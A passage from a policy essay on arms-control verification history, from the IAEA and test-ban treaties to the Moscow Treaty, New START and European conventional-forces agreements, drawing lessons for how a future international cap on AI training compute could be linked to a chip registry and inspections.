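The NPT's drafters could use an existing inspectorate, the IAEA, and had only to put members without nuclear weapons under its safeguards. Article III gives each of these members eighteen months from the start of negotiations to bring its safeguards agreement into force, but a state could miss that deadline by years. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and its agreement took effect only in 1992. In the meantime, it was bound by the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons, but the agency had no right to check all of its nuclear material.

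Building the agency first still had a large advantage. States considering the ban could see who would visit them and roughly what the visits would involve. The agency could also take on much more work without states having to negotiate its creation first.

The IAEA's inspections were weak at detecting material that nobody had declared. In 2002 an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. IAEA inspectors then investigated and, as Wasil and colleagues recount, found Iran in violation of its obligations. The agency had not made the initial discovery, but it could turn a hostile group's allegation into a finding that the Security Council acted on. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres would have the same weakness and would need tips from outside.

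### A limit that waited for its verification: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own technical means to check compliance, in practice seismometers that were often thousands of kilometres away. Seismometers record ground motion, and to estimate a yield from it, scientists have to make assumptions about the type of rock, the water in it and the path of the waves. The negotiators therefore added a data exchange, in which each side would disclose the true yields and locations of some earlier tests, along with the local geology.

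Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, recounts the ensuing dispute in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. The governments would exchange the data only once they had ratified the treaty. Before they did, the American press began to report charges of Soviet cheating, mostly from leaks. Scientists could not refute the charges, because the same measurements were compatible with yields above and below 150 kilotons. The accusations helped to block ratification, and without ratification neither side had to hand over the data that might have settled the matter. British seismologists, who allowed better for the hard rock at the Soviet site, estimated lower yields, but American experts took years to accept that the British were closer. Ifft writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has established whether the Soviet Union exceeded the limit.

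The limit had some value in the meantime. In 1976 both governments agreed to observe it while they waited for ratification, and the arrangement lasted until 1990 without the checks that, in Ifft's words, "everyone agreed" were essential. The limit constrained the Soviet Union, which had conducted at least 24 tests with reported yields above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976. According to the US Department of Defense, both sides also kept to the SALT II limits on missiles and bombers until 1986, although that treaty never entered into force.

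The United States and the Soviet Union resolved the impasse by improving verification before ratifying the treaty. In 1986 Reagan offered Gorbachev further talks on nuclear testing if they fixed the verification first, and Gorbachev agreed. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an explosion at the Nevada test site, and a month later American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan. Each team lowered a cable into a hole drilled near the bomb and measured the speed of the shock wave as it crushed the cable. Close to a nuclear explosion, that speed depends on the yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the success of these experiments for the treaty's ratification.

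The treaty entered into force in December 1990 with a new protocol. Each side could now take on-site measurements of any test by the other with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and could inspect the site of any test above 35. Even if a state planned no tests above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure some of its largest tests each year, both to check those tests and to make its own remote seismometers more accurate. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before testing stopped in 1992, and American teams never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty.

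The case suggests that a limit can come first and hold for a while, but with suspicion that nobody can resolve. It also suggests that if an AI agreement includes an exchange of technical data, the exchange should begin at signature, because a dispute might otherwise block the step that releases the data.

### A network before its treaty: the Comprehensive Test Ban

The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions and set up its own organisation to verify the ban. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States have not, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The limit and its verification became separate in practice because a preparatory commission in Vienna could build most of the monitoring system without waiting for these nine countries.

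Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War had by then worked on the methods for about two decades. The planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and 301 of the stations were in place by June 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). The stations detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles and gases. A data centre sends member governments the location, time, depth and magnitude of a suspicious event within hours. The network detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

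But this part of the system does not require anyone to enter a secret site. Inspectors can visit the place of a suspected explosion only after the treaty enters into force. Until then they can only practise, in exercises like the one described in Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The lack of on-site inspections matters for accusations about very small explosions, which are the hardest to detect from a distance. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that in late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. The Arms Control Association (2025) wants the five main nuclear powers to hold technical talks on such concerns while the treaty is not in force.

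Remote monitoring can run for decades before the limit becomes law. It hasn't persuaded the last nine states to ratify, but it gives everyone else a reason to believe that the informal halt to nuclear testing, broken only by North Korea this century, is holding.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that intrusive inspections deter governments from ratifying agreements they have signed. Among the 128 agreements in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, those with more verification mechanisms had, if anything, slightly fewer members that signed without ratifying. The team suspects domestic politics instead, and points out that an American treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. The result applies only to agreements that reached signature, so it doesn't cover cases where a government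 disliked inspections enough to stop a text during negotiations.

### A ban still without verification: the Biological Weapons Convention

This happened with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its members began negotiating a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected the proposed method because it was concerned about proprietary information. The convention had already failed badly by then, since the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme, which defectors exposed.

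Members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of the group's August 2026 session, reports that delegates had accepted 93.5% of the draft report, at least informally, by the end of the session. The group had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December. Even full agreement on the report would not create inspectors, because its verification paragraphs mostly concern what a further working group would discuss. Delegations also still disagreed about whether any resulting arrangement could be legally binding. The group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block agreement.

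CBW Events argues that the convention has nevertheless played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That is plausible, although we can't observe what governments would have done without it. A ban without verification can strengthen a norm for half a century. But once the ban exists, governments that dislike inspections can keep it as it is, and the other members have nothing more to offer them in return for accepting inspections. Someone who wants an AI limit first and verification later should probably agree on a deadline for verification and a consequence for missing it.

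### Who could inspect AI

Leklem and Maheshwari advise against having the IAEA verify compliance. They propose a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors in The Hague and long experience with private industry. It would also have a permanent monitoring network like the test-ban organisation's, to which developers could volunteer data from their own machines. Inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and others after an anomaly or a member's request.

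Leklem and Maheshwari's most original suggestion is to let unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically. An OPCW member can request such an inspection at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse, but they observe that states tend not to make accusations when the suspect has a great power as its patron. An automatic trigger would remove this political obstacle, but it would have to be very reliable. If an inspectorate monitored 1,000 clusters and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, it would face about 520 false alarms a year. A hundred inspectors in teams of five would have to investigate 26 per team, on top of routine visits, and the host states would soon lose patience.

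*Bilateral inspection* would be quicker to arrange. The MIRI draft and the AI Frontiers proposal both start with American and Chinese inspectors, which fits the record of agreements between two rivals. Chennery and colleagues also put bilateral oversight first and a multilateral inspectorate later, but they use "bilateral oversight" to mean a government overseeing a laboratory. Their data describe states inspecting other states, which lends little support to that recommendation. Inspection by two powers also leaves out third countries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with laxer rules. If serious AI projects moved abroad, the two powers would need to bring the new host countries into the agreement.

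The main reason to use *an existing body* is to save time. The IAEA already knows how to send people into sensitive sites, seal equipment and report to governments that distrust one another. But its inspectors are trained to account for nuclear material, and its members would have to agree to the new task. It might be more useful for supplying procedures and experienced managers than for carrying out the inspections.

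Whoever verifies the agreement will face the *dual-use* problem, that the same chips can serve harmless and dangerous purposes. The test-ban negotiators faced a version of it in 1974, because the Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to dig canals and put out oil-well fires, and no instrument could detect whether an explosion was meant for peaceful purposes. They avoided having to judge intent by classifying explosions by location. Each side declared its weapon test sites, and any explosion inside them counted as a weapons test, while any explosion elsewhere fell under a separate treaty with its own inspections. An AI agreement could likewise apply its strictest rules to every large computation in certain registered facilities, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors would then have to judge purpose less often, though they would still need to judge capability if the agreement limited it directly.

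People qualified to make those judgements are expensive. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior machine-learning engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty such engineers would cost $25 million to $150 million a year at market rates, and the upper figure exceeds the test-ban organisation's entire budget. Governments could afford this, but paying some inspectors ten times as much as others would be awkward in an international civil service. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years of service, which Leklem and Maheshwari say already drives away expertise. An agency could save money by using ordinary inspectors to count chips and check seals, and specialists only to examine code and models. Governments could also lend experts for short periods. The American test-ban delegation of 1974 included two university geophysicists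 who represented no agency, and Ifft recalls that they were a useful check on official views that "were not always correct".

*Speed* is harder to achieve. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. The Biological Weapons Convention holds review conferences every five years, and the working group's chair worries that some decisions might have to wait until 2032. If AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, they would change two to ten times between conferences. A new inspectorate would therefore need authority to revise its technical procedures without asking every member each time. Two governments can move faster when they want to, though the threshold treaty took only five weeks to negotiate and then more than sixteen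 years to enter into force.

For AI, governments might do best to begin with the measures that need the least access. They could start tracking chips and large data centres now, much as the test-ban commission built its stations, without first agreeing on the limit. The United States and China could also try out inspection methods on each other before either depends on them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1988. Each might let the other's experts measure one agreed training run at one data centre and compare the result with the declared amount of computation. If they recorded the results in a form that outsiders could check, a later inspectorate could take over the methods.

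## Linking a limit to its verification: the Moscow Treaty and New START

If governments start tracking AI chips before they agree on a cap, the cap will have to refer to a registry that its drafters did not design. The United States and Russia faced this problem with nuclear warheads in 2002. The Moscow Treaty (formally the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty) capped each side's strategic warheads, the ones for long-range missiles and bombers, but had no verification of its own. The two governments looked to the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) for verification, but it expired three years before the new cap was due to apply. In 2010 they put limits and inspections together in one treaty, New START, but the inspections stopped nearly six years before the limits did.

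### Article II and the Joint Declaration

Presidents Bush and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002. It has five articles and fewer than 500 words, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*. Article I commits each side to reducing its strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012. Only the upper figure could work as a ceiling. The range comes from a speech Bush gave in November 2001.

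Article II is a single sentence in which the parties agree that START I "remains in force in accordance with its terms". It does not give either party the right to use START I inspections to check the new limit, and it does not extend START I. *Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a history of the treaty written for the US Congress, reports that the Bush administration told legislators the article was meant to make clear that the two treaties were separate.

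The promise to use START for verification is in a separate document, which the presidents signed the same day. In the *Joint Declaration by President George W. Bush and President Vladimir V. Putin*, Bush and Putin (2002) said that START's provisions would be "the foundation for providing confidence, transparency, and predictability" in further reductions, and that supplementary measures were "to be agreed". This was a political commitment, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Issue Statement on Strategic Cooperation* reported that American officials could not describe the supplementary measures at the time. The two governments never agreed on them, and disbanded a working group on transparency after four meetings, the last in January 2005.

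The Moscow Treaty bound both sides to reduce their warheads, and START required them to accept inspections designed for a different limit. Only a non-binding declaration connected the two obligations.

### Two ways to count the same warheads

Under START I, the parties exchanged a full set of data on their missiles, bombers and bases every six months and notified each other of changes in between, as Sokov describes in *START I Treaty*. In the first seven years, the United States carried out 335 inspections and Russia 243. The parties also shared the signals that missiles transmit during test flights.

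Most of this information was about missiles, submarines and bombers. The parties counted warheads only indirectly, by agreeing on a number for each type of weapon and multiplying:

warheads under START = number of launchers of each type × agreed warheads for that type, added up over all types

The number of warheads attributed to a weapon under START could differ a good deal from the number it carried. An American bomber equipped with cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads but could carry 20. The United States also retired 50 Peacekeeper missiles, which counted as eight warheads each, but left their silos standing, so the empty silos still counted as 400 warheads.

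For the Moscow Treaty, the United States counted only *operationally deployed* warheads, meaning those on missiles in service, on bombers or at bomber bases (apart from some spares). In July 2009, the United States had 5,916 warheads under START rules. A State Department report from the same summer gave 2,126 under the American definition. Both figures could be correct, but a Russian official could not have worked out the second from the first alone.

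START inspectors could look at the top of a missile to confirm that it carried no more warheads than the agreed number. But the US Navy hid the design of its warheads under a shield, which had a space for each of the eight warheads that a Trident missile was allowed. Inspectors could see that there were no more than eight warheads, but not whether any of the spaces were empty.

The United States planned to count the warheads on 12 submarines with 24 missiles each, or 288 missiles. By Woolf's figures, these missiles would carry between 1,056 and 1,152 warheads, about four each. If inspectors had checked every missile and found nothing wrong, they could have concluded only that the total was no higher than 288 × 8 = 2,304. That is more than the Moscow Treaty allowed for the entire American arsenal.

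START data could therefore prove compliance with the new cap only if a side's START total fell to 2,200 or below. Neither side's total fell that far, and Russia's was still 3,897 in July 2009. The data were still useful, because a state that scrapped launchers also reduced the number of warheads it could deploy, and Russia was scrapping many. American officials seem to have been undecided about how useful the data were. The State Department called START information "important" for monitoring the Moscow Treaty in 2005 but only "additional" in 2006. Press reports from 2004 said US intelligence believed Russia could deploy a few hundred warheads above the limit without detection.

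The two governments also never agreed on what a strategic warhead was. Article I refers to earlier statements by the two presidents, and only Bush's contains the words "operationally deployed". Russia did not say publicly how it counted. Since neither side routinely keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, Russia could have left bomber weapons out. It had 76 bombers in 2009, each able to carry up to 16 cruise missiles, so this choice alone might have changed its total by as many as 1,216 warheads.

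### The case for a short treaty

Bush had not wanted a treaty. In November 2001 he announced that the United States would make its cuts unilaterally, and said the two countries did not need "endless hours of arms control discussions". He thought a handshake would be enough, though he offered to write the numbers on a piece of paper. Putin wanted a legally binding text with counting rules like START's. Woolf judges that Russia prevailed on the form of the agreement and the United States on its content.

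The administration had practical reasons to avoid START's rules. To remove a missile from the START count, a state had to blow up or excavate its silo, and to remove a bomber it could cut off the wings and tail. The US Navy had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional weapons and did not want to pay to remove their launch tubes. If everything that could carry a warhead had counted, the force the Pentagon planned to keep would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads. The administration also wanted to be able to return warheads to service if relations with another power worsened.

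The two sides began negotiating the Moscow Treaty in January 2002 and signed it in May, whereas START I had taken from May 1982 to July 1991. Secretary of State Colin Powell told senators that the United States would learn enough about Russian forces without a formal monitoring system, partly through START and partly through an American programme that paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons.

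Some Pentagon officials had opposed any binding limit on warheads but would have accepted binding procedures for verifying how many each side had deployed, which was almost the reverse of the final treaty. In March 2002 Bush called verification "the most important thing" in the coming agreement, but the treaty he signed two months later set a binding limit without any verification.

The best evidence for the administration's approach is that the cuts happened. The United States reached 2,200 warheads by February 2009, more than three years early, and the State Department reported that both countries were ahead of schedule. But Bush had decided on the American cuts before the talks began, and Russia could not afford to keep its old missiles, so the treaty never had to restrain a government that wanted more warheads than the limit allowed.

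### The case against it

Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, makes the critics' case against the Moscow Treaty in Defense One's *John Bolton Keeps Citing This 2002 Pact as an Arms-Control Model*, written when Bolton was Donald Trump's national security adviser. Pifer calls the treaty unverifiable. Each side was trusted to count its own warheads, and START inspections were unsuited to checking those counts because they verified only a maximum. He writes that the two sides may not even have counted the same things, and that nobody can find out now. He also doubts that Russia would sign such a treaty again, since it accepted this one when it was poor and had little choice.

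Other critics objected that the treaty didn't require either side to destroy a warhead or a missile, and that it set no intermediate targets. Powell told the Senate that the treaty "will allow you to have as many warheads as you want", provided that the extra ones were in storage. The ceiling was due to apply on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire, so a government could have doubled its arsenal in 2008 without violating the treaty.

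The Moscow Treaty's commission was supposed to meet twice a year, but it had few rules to interpret, and Woolf says it rarely met because there was so little to dispute. NTI's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)* lists two meetings each in 2004, 2006 and 2007. In 2006 and 2007, the parties gave each other confidential briefings on their forces, but they had no agreed standard for judging the information.

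In 2003 the US Senate approved the treaty by 95 votes to 0, after rejecting an amendment that would have made intelligence agencies report each year on how well they could monitor Russian compliance. It did require an annual report from the president, covering anything learned through START and whether the two sides were considering extending START's verification beyond December 2009. The Senate had therefore noticed the problem with the dates and responded by requiring progress reports.

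In 2009, days before formal talks on replacing START began, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, put the objection most bluntly: "Without START, the Moscow treaty is a meaningless text." That goes too far as a legal claim, because the treaty had its own numerical limit and expiry date and would have remained binding. He may also have had a tactical reason for saying it. With START gone, the American concept of operationally deployed warheads, which Russia had never liked, would have been the only definition left with any basis in a treaty. But he was largely right about verification, because without START Russia would have had to take the American figure on trust.

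### Fourteen months without inspections

START I entered into force on 5 December 1994 for a term of fifteen years, so anyone drafting the Moscow Treaty in 2002 could see that START's inspections would end on 5 December 2009, three years and 26 days before the Moscow Treaty's cap applied. The parties could extend START by five years at a time, and one extension would have continued the inspections until December 2014.

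The United States and Russia began discussing START's future in 2006. Russia asked for a new treaty with detailed rules, while the Bush administration proposed to keep some of the monitoring and drop the rest. The Obama administration then began negotiating a full replacement, but the two governments let START expire before they finished. According to Sokov, both had come to find START too complicated and too expensive to continue.

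For the next fourteen months, the Moscow Treaty's warhead limit was in force between the United States and Russia without inspections or regular data exchanges. Both countries still had satellites and other national technical means, but START's ban on interfering with them had lapsed, along with its ban on encrypting missile test signals. Russia had not declared how many operationally deployed strategic warheads it had, but outside experts estimated in January 2010 that the number was close to 2,600.

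That estimate was about 400 above the ceiling, but this was not a violation because Russia had almost three more years to get down to 2,200. For the same reason, there was little for either government to judge, and neither seems to have published a finding on the other's compliance during the gap. The American president still had to send the Senate a report each April, but after December 2009 it could contain no new information from START.

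The Moscow Treaty allowed a later agreement to replace it early (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002). New START did so on 5 February 2011, so the Moscow Treaty's ceiling never took effect. The gap did no visible harm, but the two countries were lucky that it came when relations were good enough to negotiate a new treaty and neither was trying to build up. A gap of the same length after 2022 would have been far more worrying.

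### New START: limits and verification in one treaty

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites.

The negotiators also corrected the counting problem. At a missile base, the host now had to declare how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The limit, the declaration and the inspection all applied to the warheads actually on the missiles. Bombers were an exception, because each counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

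Even with shared definitions, the two countries disagreed about what counted toward the limits. Both declared that they had met the limits by 2018, but Russia accused the United States of doing so by wrongly excluding weapons it had converted so that they could no longer launch or carry nuclear arms. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), from Russian state media, lists the disputed items as 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52 bombers and says that they put the United States 101 over the limit. (These total 97, and Sputnik does not account for the other four.) Under New START, though, Russia could at least identify exactly which launchers it objected to and raise them in a commission that had detailed rules to apply.

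Verification then declined in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The two governments extended the treaty for five years anyway in February 2021. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine. He did not withdraw from the treaty and promised to respect its limits. The data exchange also ended that year.

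| Period | Limit in law | Regular data exchange | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2003 – Dec 2009 | Moscow Treaty, due at end of 2012 (START I's higher ceiling until then) | Yes, through START I | Yes, through START I |
| Dec 2009 – Feb 2011 | Moscow Treaty, due at end of 2012 | No | No |
| Feb 2011 – 2020 | New START | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 – Feb 2023 | New START | Yes | No |
| Feb 2023 – Feb 2026 | New START, with Russian participation suspended | No | No |
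| Since Feb 2026 | None | No | No |

The second and fifth rows look alike, although one comes from a pair of linked treaties and the other from a single package. Putting the inspections in the same treaty as the limits did not keep them going once one side refused, but it gave the other side grounds to respond. When START I expired in 2009, inspections ended without either side breaking a promise. When Russia kept inspectors out in 2023, it was refusing something it had agreed to in the same treaty as the limits, and the United States could treat that as a reason to stop sending its own data.

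### What each side did about the limits

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump never formally replied, according to the Reuters report *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*, published by Geo News. He wanted a better deal that included China, which refused because its arsenal was much smaller. Hours before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Russia's foreign ministry said it assumed both sides were now free to choose their next steps.

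The American position was simpler. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said the treaty "and its central limits have expired" (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Trump called New START a badly negotiated deal that was "being grossly violated" (The Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026).

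For about a week it seemed that the limits might continue informally. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing them for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that any extension would have to be formal, according to The Independent's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia's moratorium would last "only as long as the United States does not exceed the aforementioned limits", as translated in CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). He said Russia had reason to believe the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them.

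By the summer Russian officials sounded much less hopeful. In July Ryabkov said that the United States had chosen an arms race by refusing to observe the central limits voluntarily (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). Later that month Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, conceded that the United States had not announced an increase in warheads. But he claimed that Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and re-equip some aircraft for nuclear weapons (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026, on a Russian state news site). Six months after the expiry there was still no dialogue on the limits, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'Better' Became the Enemy of the Good", 2026).

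In November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Outsiders could confirm only part of this. Silos, submarines and bomber bases are visible from space, so a large breach of the launcher limits would probably have been noticed. The number of warheads inside a missile is not visible, so Lavrov had made Russia's restraint depend on the quantity that Russia was least able to observe. It was also the quantity that either side could raise fastest. Experts quoted by Geo News thought that each country could add hundreds of warheads within a couple of years.

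Independent estimates also don't show whether the two countries are within New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. Fox News cites experts who put the number at about 1,700 on each side, but New START counted each bomber as one warhead, and the estimates may include all the bombs and cruise missiles kept for it. Without the old declarations, nobody outside the two governments can reliably convert one count into the other. The same problem arose in 2009, with different definitions.

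### What an AI cap would have to say about a chip registry

Suppose that several states cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure in the MIRI draft, and rely on a separate chip registry that already exists. The clause linking them could be nearly as short as the Moscow Treaty's Article II and still do a great deal more. For example:

> 1. Each Party shall belong to the Registry. Any Party may use the Registry's data and inspections to verify the cap, and a false entry in the Registry is a breach of this Agreement.
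> 2. The definitions in Annex A apply to this Agreement and to the Registry.
> 3. The cap takes effect when the Registry has completed its first inventory. It ends one year before the Registry does, and any extension of the cap extends the Registry.
> 4. If the Registry provides no data or no inspections for 14 days, for whatever reason, the inspections in Annex B begin at once. If the Registry has not resumed after 180 days, the cap ends unless the Parties agree to keep it.

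The first paragraph grants the right that Bush and Putin left to a political declaration. That right matters more for AI than for warheads, because states might set up a registry for a narrower purpose, such as enforcing export controls, and object when others use their data for anything else. The membership rule is also harder to satisfy for AI. The Moscow Treaty and START had nearly the same parties, but an AI registry could easily have thirty members of which only five accept the cap, or thirty states could accept the cap with only five of them in the registry.

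#### Shared definitions

A chip registry and a training cap would differ in much the same way as START and the Moscow Treaty did. An inspector can use the registry to count chips, but the cap limits training operations, so the registry gives only the maximum number of operations a cluster could have performed. Because a large data centre can perform far more than 10²⁴ FLOP in a year without training anything, the registry alone could confirm compliance only for the smallest clusters.

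New START solved the problem by having each side declare the actual figure and letting inspectors check it. Under an AI agreement, each side would similarly declare what each large cluster did, and inspectors could check a run of their choice. If the registry does not provide for this, the cap agreement must, because better chip counting would not help.

Annex A would have to settle what counts as an AI chip, how to convert different chips into H100-equivalents, where one cluster ends and the next begins, and when several shorter runs count as one. It should also cover when a state can remove a chip from the count. Russia's complaint about the converted launchers suggests that states will dispute these removals. A state will say that it has disabled 5,000 chips, or modified them so that they can no longer train models, and its rival will want to see for itself that nobody can reverse the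 change.

Chips change faster than missiles, so the annex also needs a rule for updates. If the cap adopts the registry's definitions as they stood on the day of signature, the two agreements' definitions will diverge with the first new generation of chips. If it also adopts any later changes to them, states give up their veto over changes to the cap. A reasonable compromise would be to apply technical changes to both agreements automatically unless a party objects within, say, 60 days.

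#### Matching dates

The cap should start only once the registry can check it, and it should end no later than the registry does. In the example, the registry lasts a year longer than the cap so that inspectors can examine training runs from the cap's final months. A cap should also apply throughout the term of its agreement. If an AI agreement copied the Moscow Treaty's timetable, developers could train models without limit until the last day.

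Giving a cap and its verification the same expiry date prevents an avoidable failure, in which the cap loses its verification on a date already stated in the text. It also stops governments from renewing the popular half of the arrangement and letting the unpopular half lapse. It did not save New START, whose limits and inspections were designed to expire together.

#### If the registry lapses

The drafters could let the cap end if the registry ends. No state would then have to keep to the cap after losing the means to check that others were complying. But any member could escape the cap by obstructing the registry, which would look less serious than leaving the cap itself. If its rivals were the first to say that the cap no longer applied, they might be blamed for the collapse.

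They could let the *cap continue for a fixed period* to give diplomats time to repair the registry. A few months without verification may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, because a build-up takes a year or two to matter. AI allows much less time, because 10,000 H100s at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A government that kept to the cap for 180 days without verification would give a dishonest rival time for about sixty forbidden runs.

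The cap could also *move to a named fallback*, as in the example. Annex B might give the parties' own inspectors a right to enter every data centre above a certain size, starting from the last complete register. They would miss small sites, and the register would gradually go out of date as new chips appeared, but they would keep the largest clusters under observation while the registry was down. The parties would have to train inspectors and agree on procedures for visits before the fallback was needed. Bush and Putin's supplementary measures were a fallback of a sort, but the two governments never agreed on what those measures would be.

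The example combines the second and third options. It also starts the clock when data or inspections stop, whatever the treaty's legal status. This is based on New START, whose inspections stopped because of a pandemic while the treaty remained formally in full operation for the next three years. Neither government had to decide anything, and in 2021 they extended the limits without setting a date for inspections to resume. A rule triggered by a party announcing its withdrawal or suspension would not have applied until 2023.

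A similar default could help when the cap is due to expire. Putin's offer to prolong the New START limits failed partly because Trump did not answer it, and without an answer the limits lapsed. Drafters could instead have the cap and the registry both continue for another year unless a party objects in writing. A president determined to end the limits would object, as Trump might well have done, but if a president had not yet decided, the inspectors would stay in place.

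## Dividing the work among several agreements: conventional forces in Europe

The Moscow Treaty depended on one other agreement for its verification. For conventional (non-nuclear) forces in Europe, governments had divided the work among three agreements, concluded between 1990 and 1992: the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the Vienna Document and the Treaty on Open Skies. The CFE Treaty capped heavy weapons and let inspectors count them, the Vienna Document gave states warning of one another's exercises, and Open Skies let them photograph one another's territory from the air. In *Enhancing Security Cooperation in Europe*, Delawie (2013), an American official, called the CFE Treaty and the Vienna Document "complementary, not interchangeable". Russia had already stopped applying the CFE Treaty by then, and within ten years Western governments were learning little about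 Russian forces from either of the other two agreements.

### What each agreement did

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the *CFE Treaty* in November 1990 to make a surprise attack in Europe harder. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could have at most 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The treaty also set lower limits on ground weapons in a series of zones around Germany, so that neither side could mass its forces along the old front line.

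*Conventional Arms Control and American Policy in the 21st Century* (McCausland, 2010) reports that members had destroyed more than 70,000 weapons and carried out 3,500 inspections by the end of 2000. An old tank counted the same as a new one, so the alliances scrapped their oldest equipment, passed newer models between members, and ended up with smaller but better forces. McCausland reports that many experts think the inspections reduced tensions more than the destruction of weapons did.

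Each year members declared every unit that held these weapons, its location and how many it held, and during the year they reported any change of 10% or more. According to Richter (2021) in *A Framework for Arms Control*, a study published by Austria's defence ministry, other members could inspect 15% of a country's declared units each year, and could use up to 23% of those inspections to search areas where they suspected undeclared weapons. With ten extra visits that Russia accepted in 1996, this came to almost 50 inspections a year in Russia.

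The *Vienna Document* is a political commitment among all members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), now 57 states, many of which belonged to neither alliance. Members last updated it in 2011. They exchange data on their active combat units once a year but don't report changes in between. They must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invite observers if it reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. (Other thresholds cover artillery, armoured vehicles and landings.) The document also limits each state to one exercise with more than 40,000 troops in three years.

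The Vienna Document requires far fewer checks than the CFE Treaty did. Each year, a state has to accept one visit for every 60 active combat units, plus three inspections of areas with ongoing military activity. For Russia in 2021, that meant three visits and three inspections. A unit is visited on average once every 60 years, compared with about once every seven years for a declared unit under the CFE Treaty.

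*Open Skies* entered into force in 2002 and had 34 members by 2020. Its area ran from Vancouver to Vladivostok, so it included North America and Russia east of the Urals, which the other two agreements left out. The United States had to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus together. Larger European countries such as Germany and France had to accept up to 12, and the smallest up to two. No state could use more than half its own quota over a single country, so the United States could fly over Russia at most 21 times a year. The cameras could show details as small as about 30 centimetres. Crews from both sides flew together, which made the pictures hard to dispute, and every other member could buy copies.

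A tank battalion in western Russia was subject to the CFE Treaty, the Vienna Document and the Open Skies Treaty. Russia declared it under the first two, inspectors from either could visit it, and any Open Skies member's aircraft could photograph it. Other information often came from only one agreement. CFE inspectors could enter storage depots, which the Vienna Document doesn't cover. Only the Vienna Document provided warning before an exercise began, and only Open Skies allowed observation of Siberia. None of the three limited long-range missiles or required states to declare them, although Open Skies cameras could distinguish one type of missile from another.

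### Following one troop concentration through all three

Suppose a government moves three brigades to training grounds near a neighbour's border while all three agreements are working. Each brigade has 4,000 troops and 90 tanks, for a total of 12,000 troops and 270 tanks.

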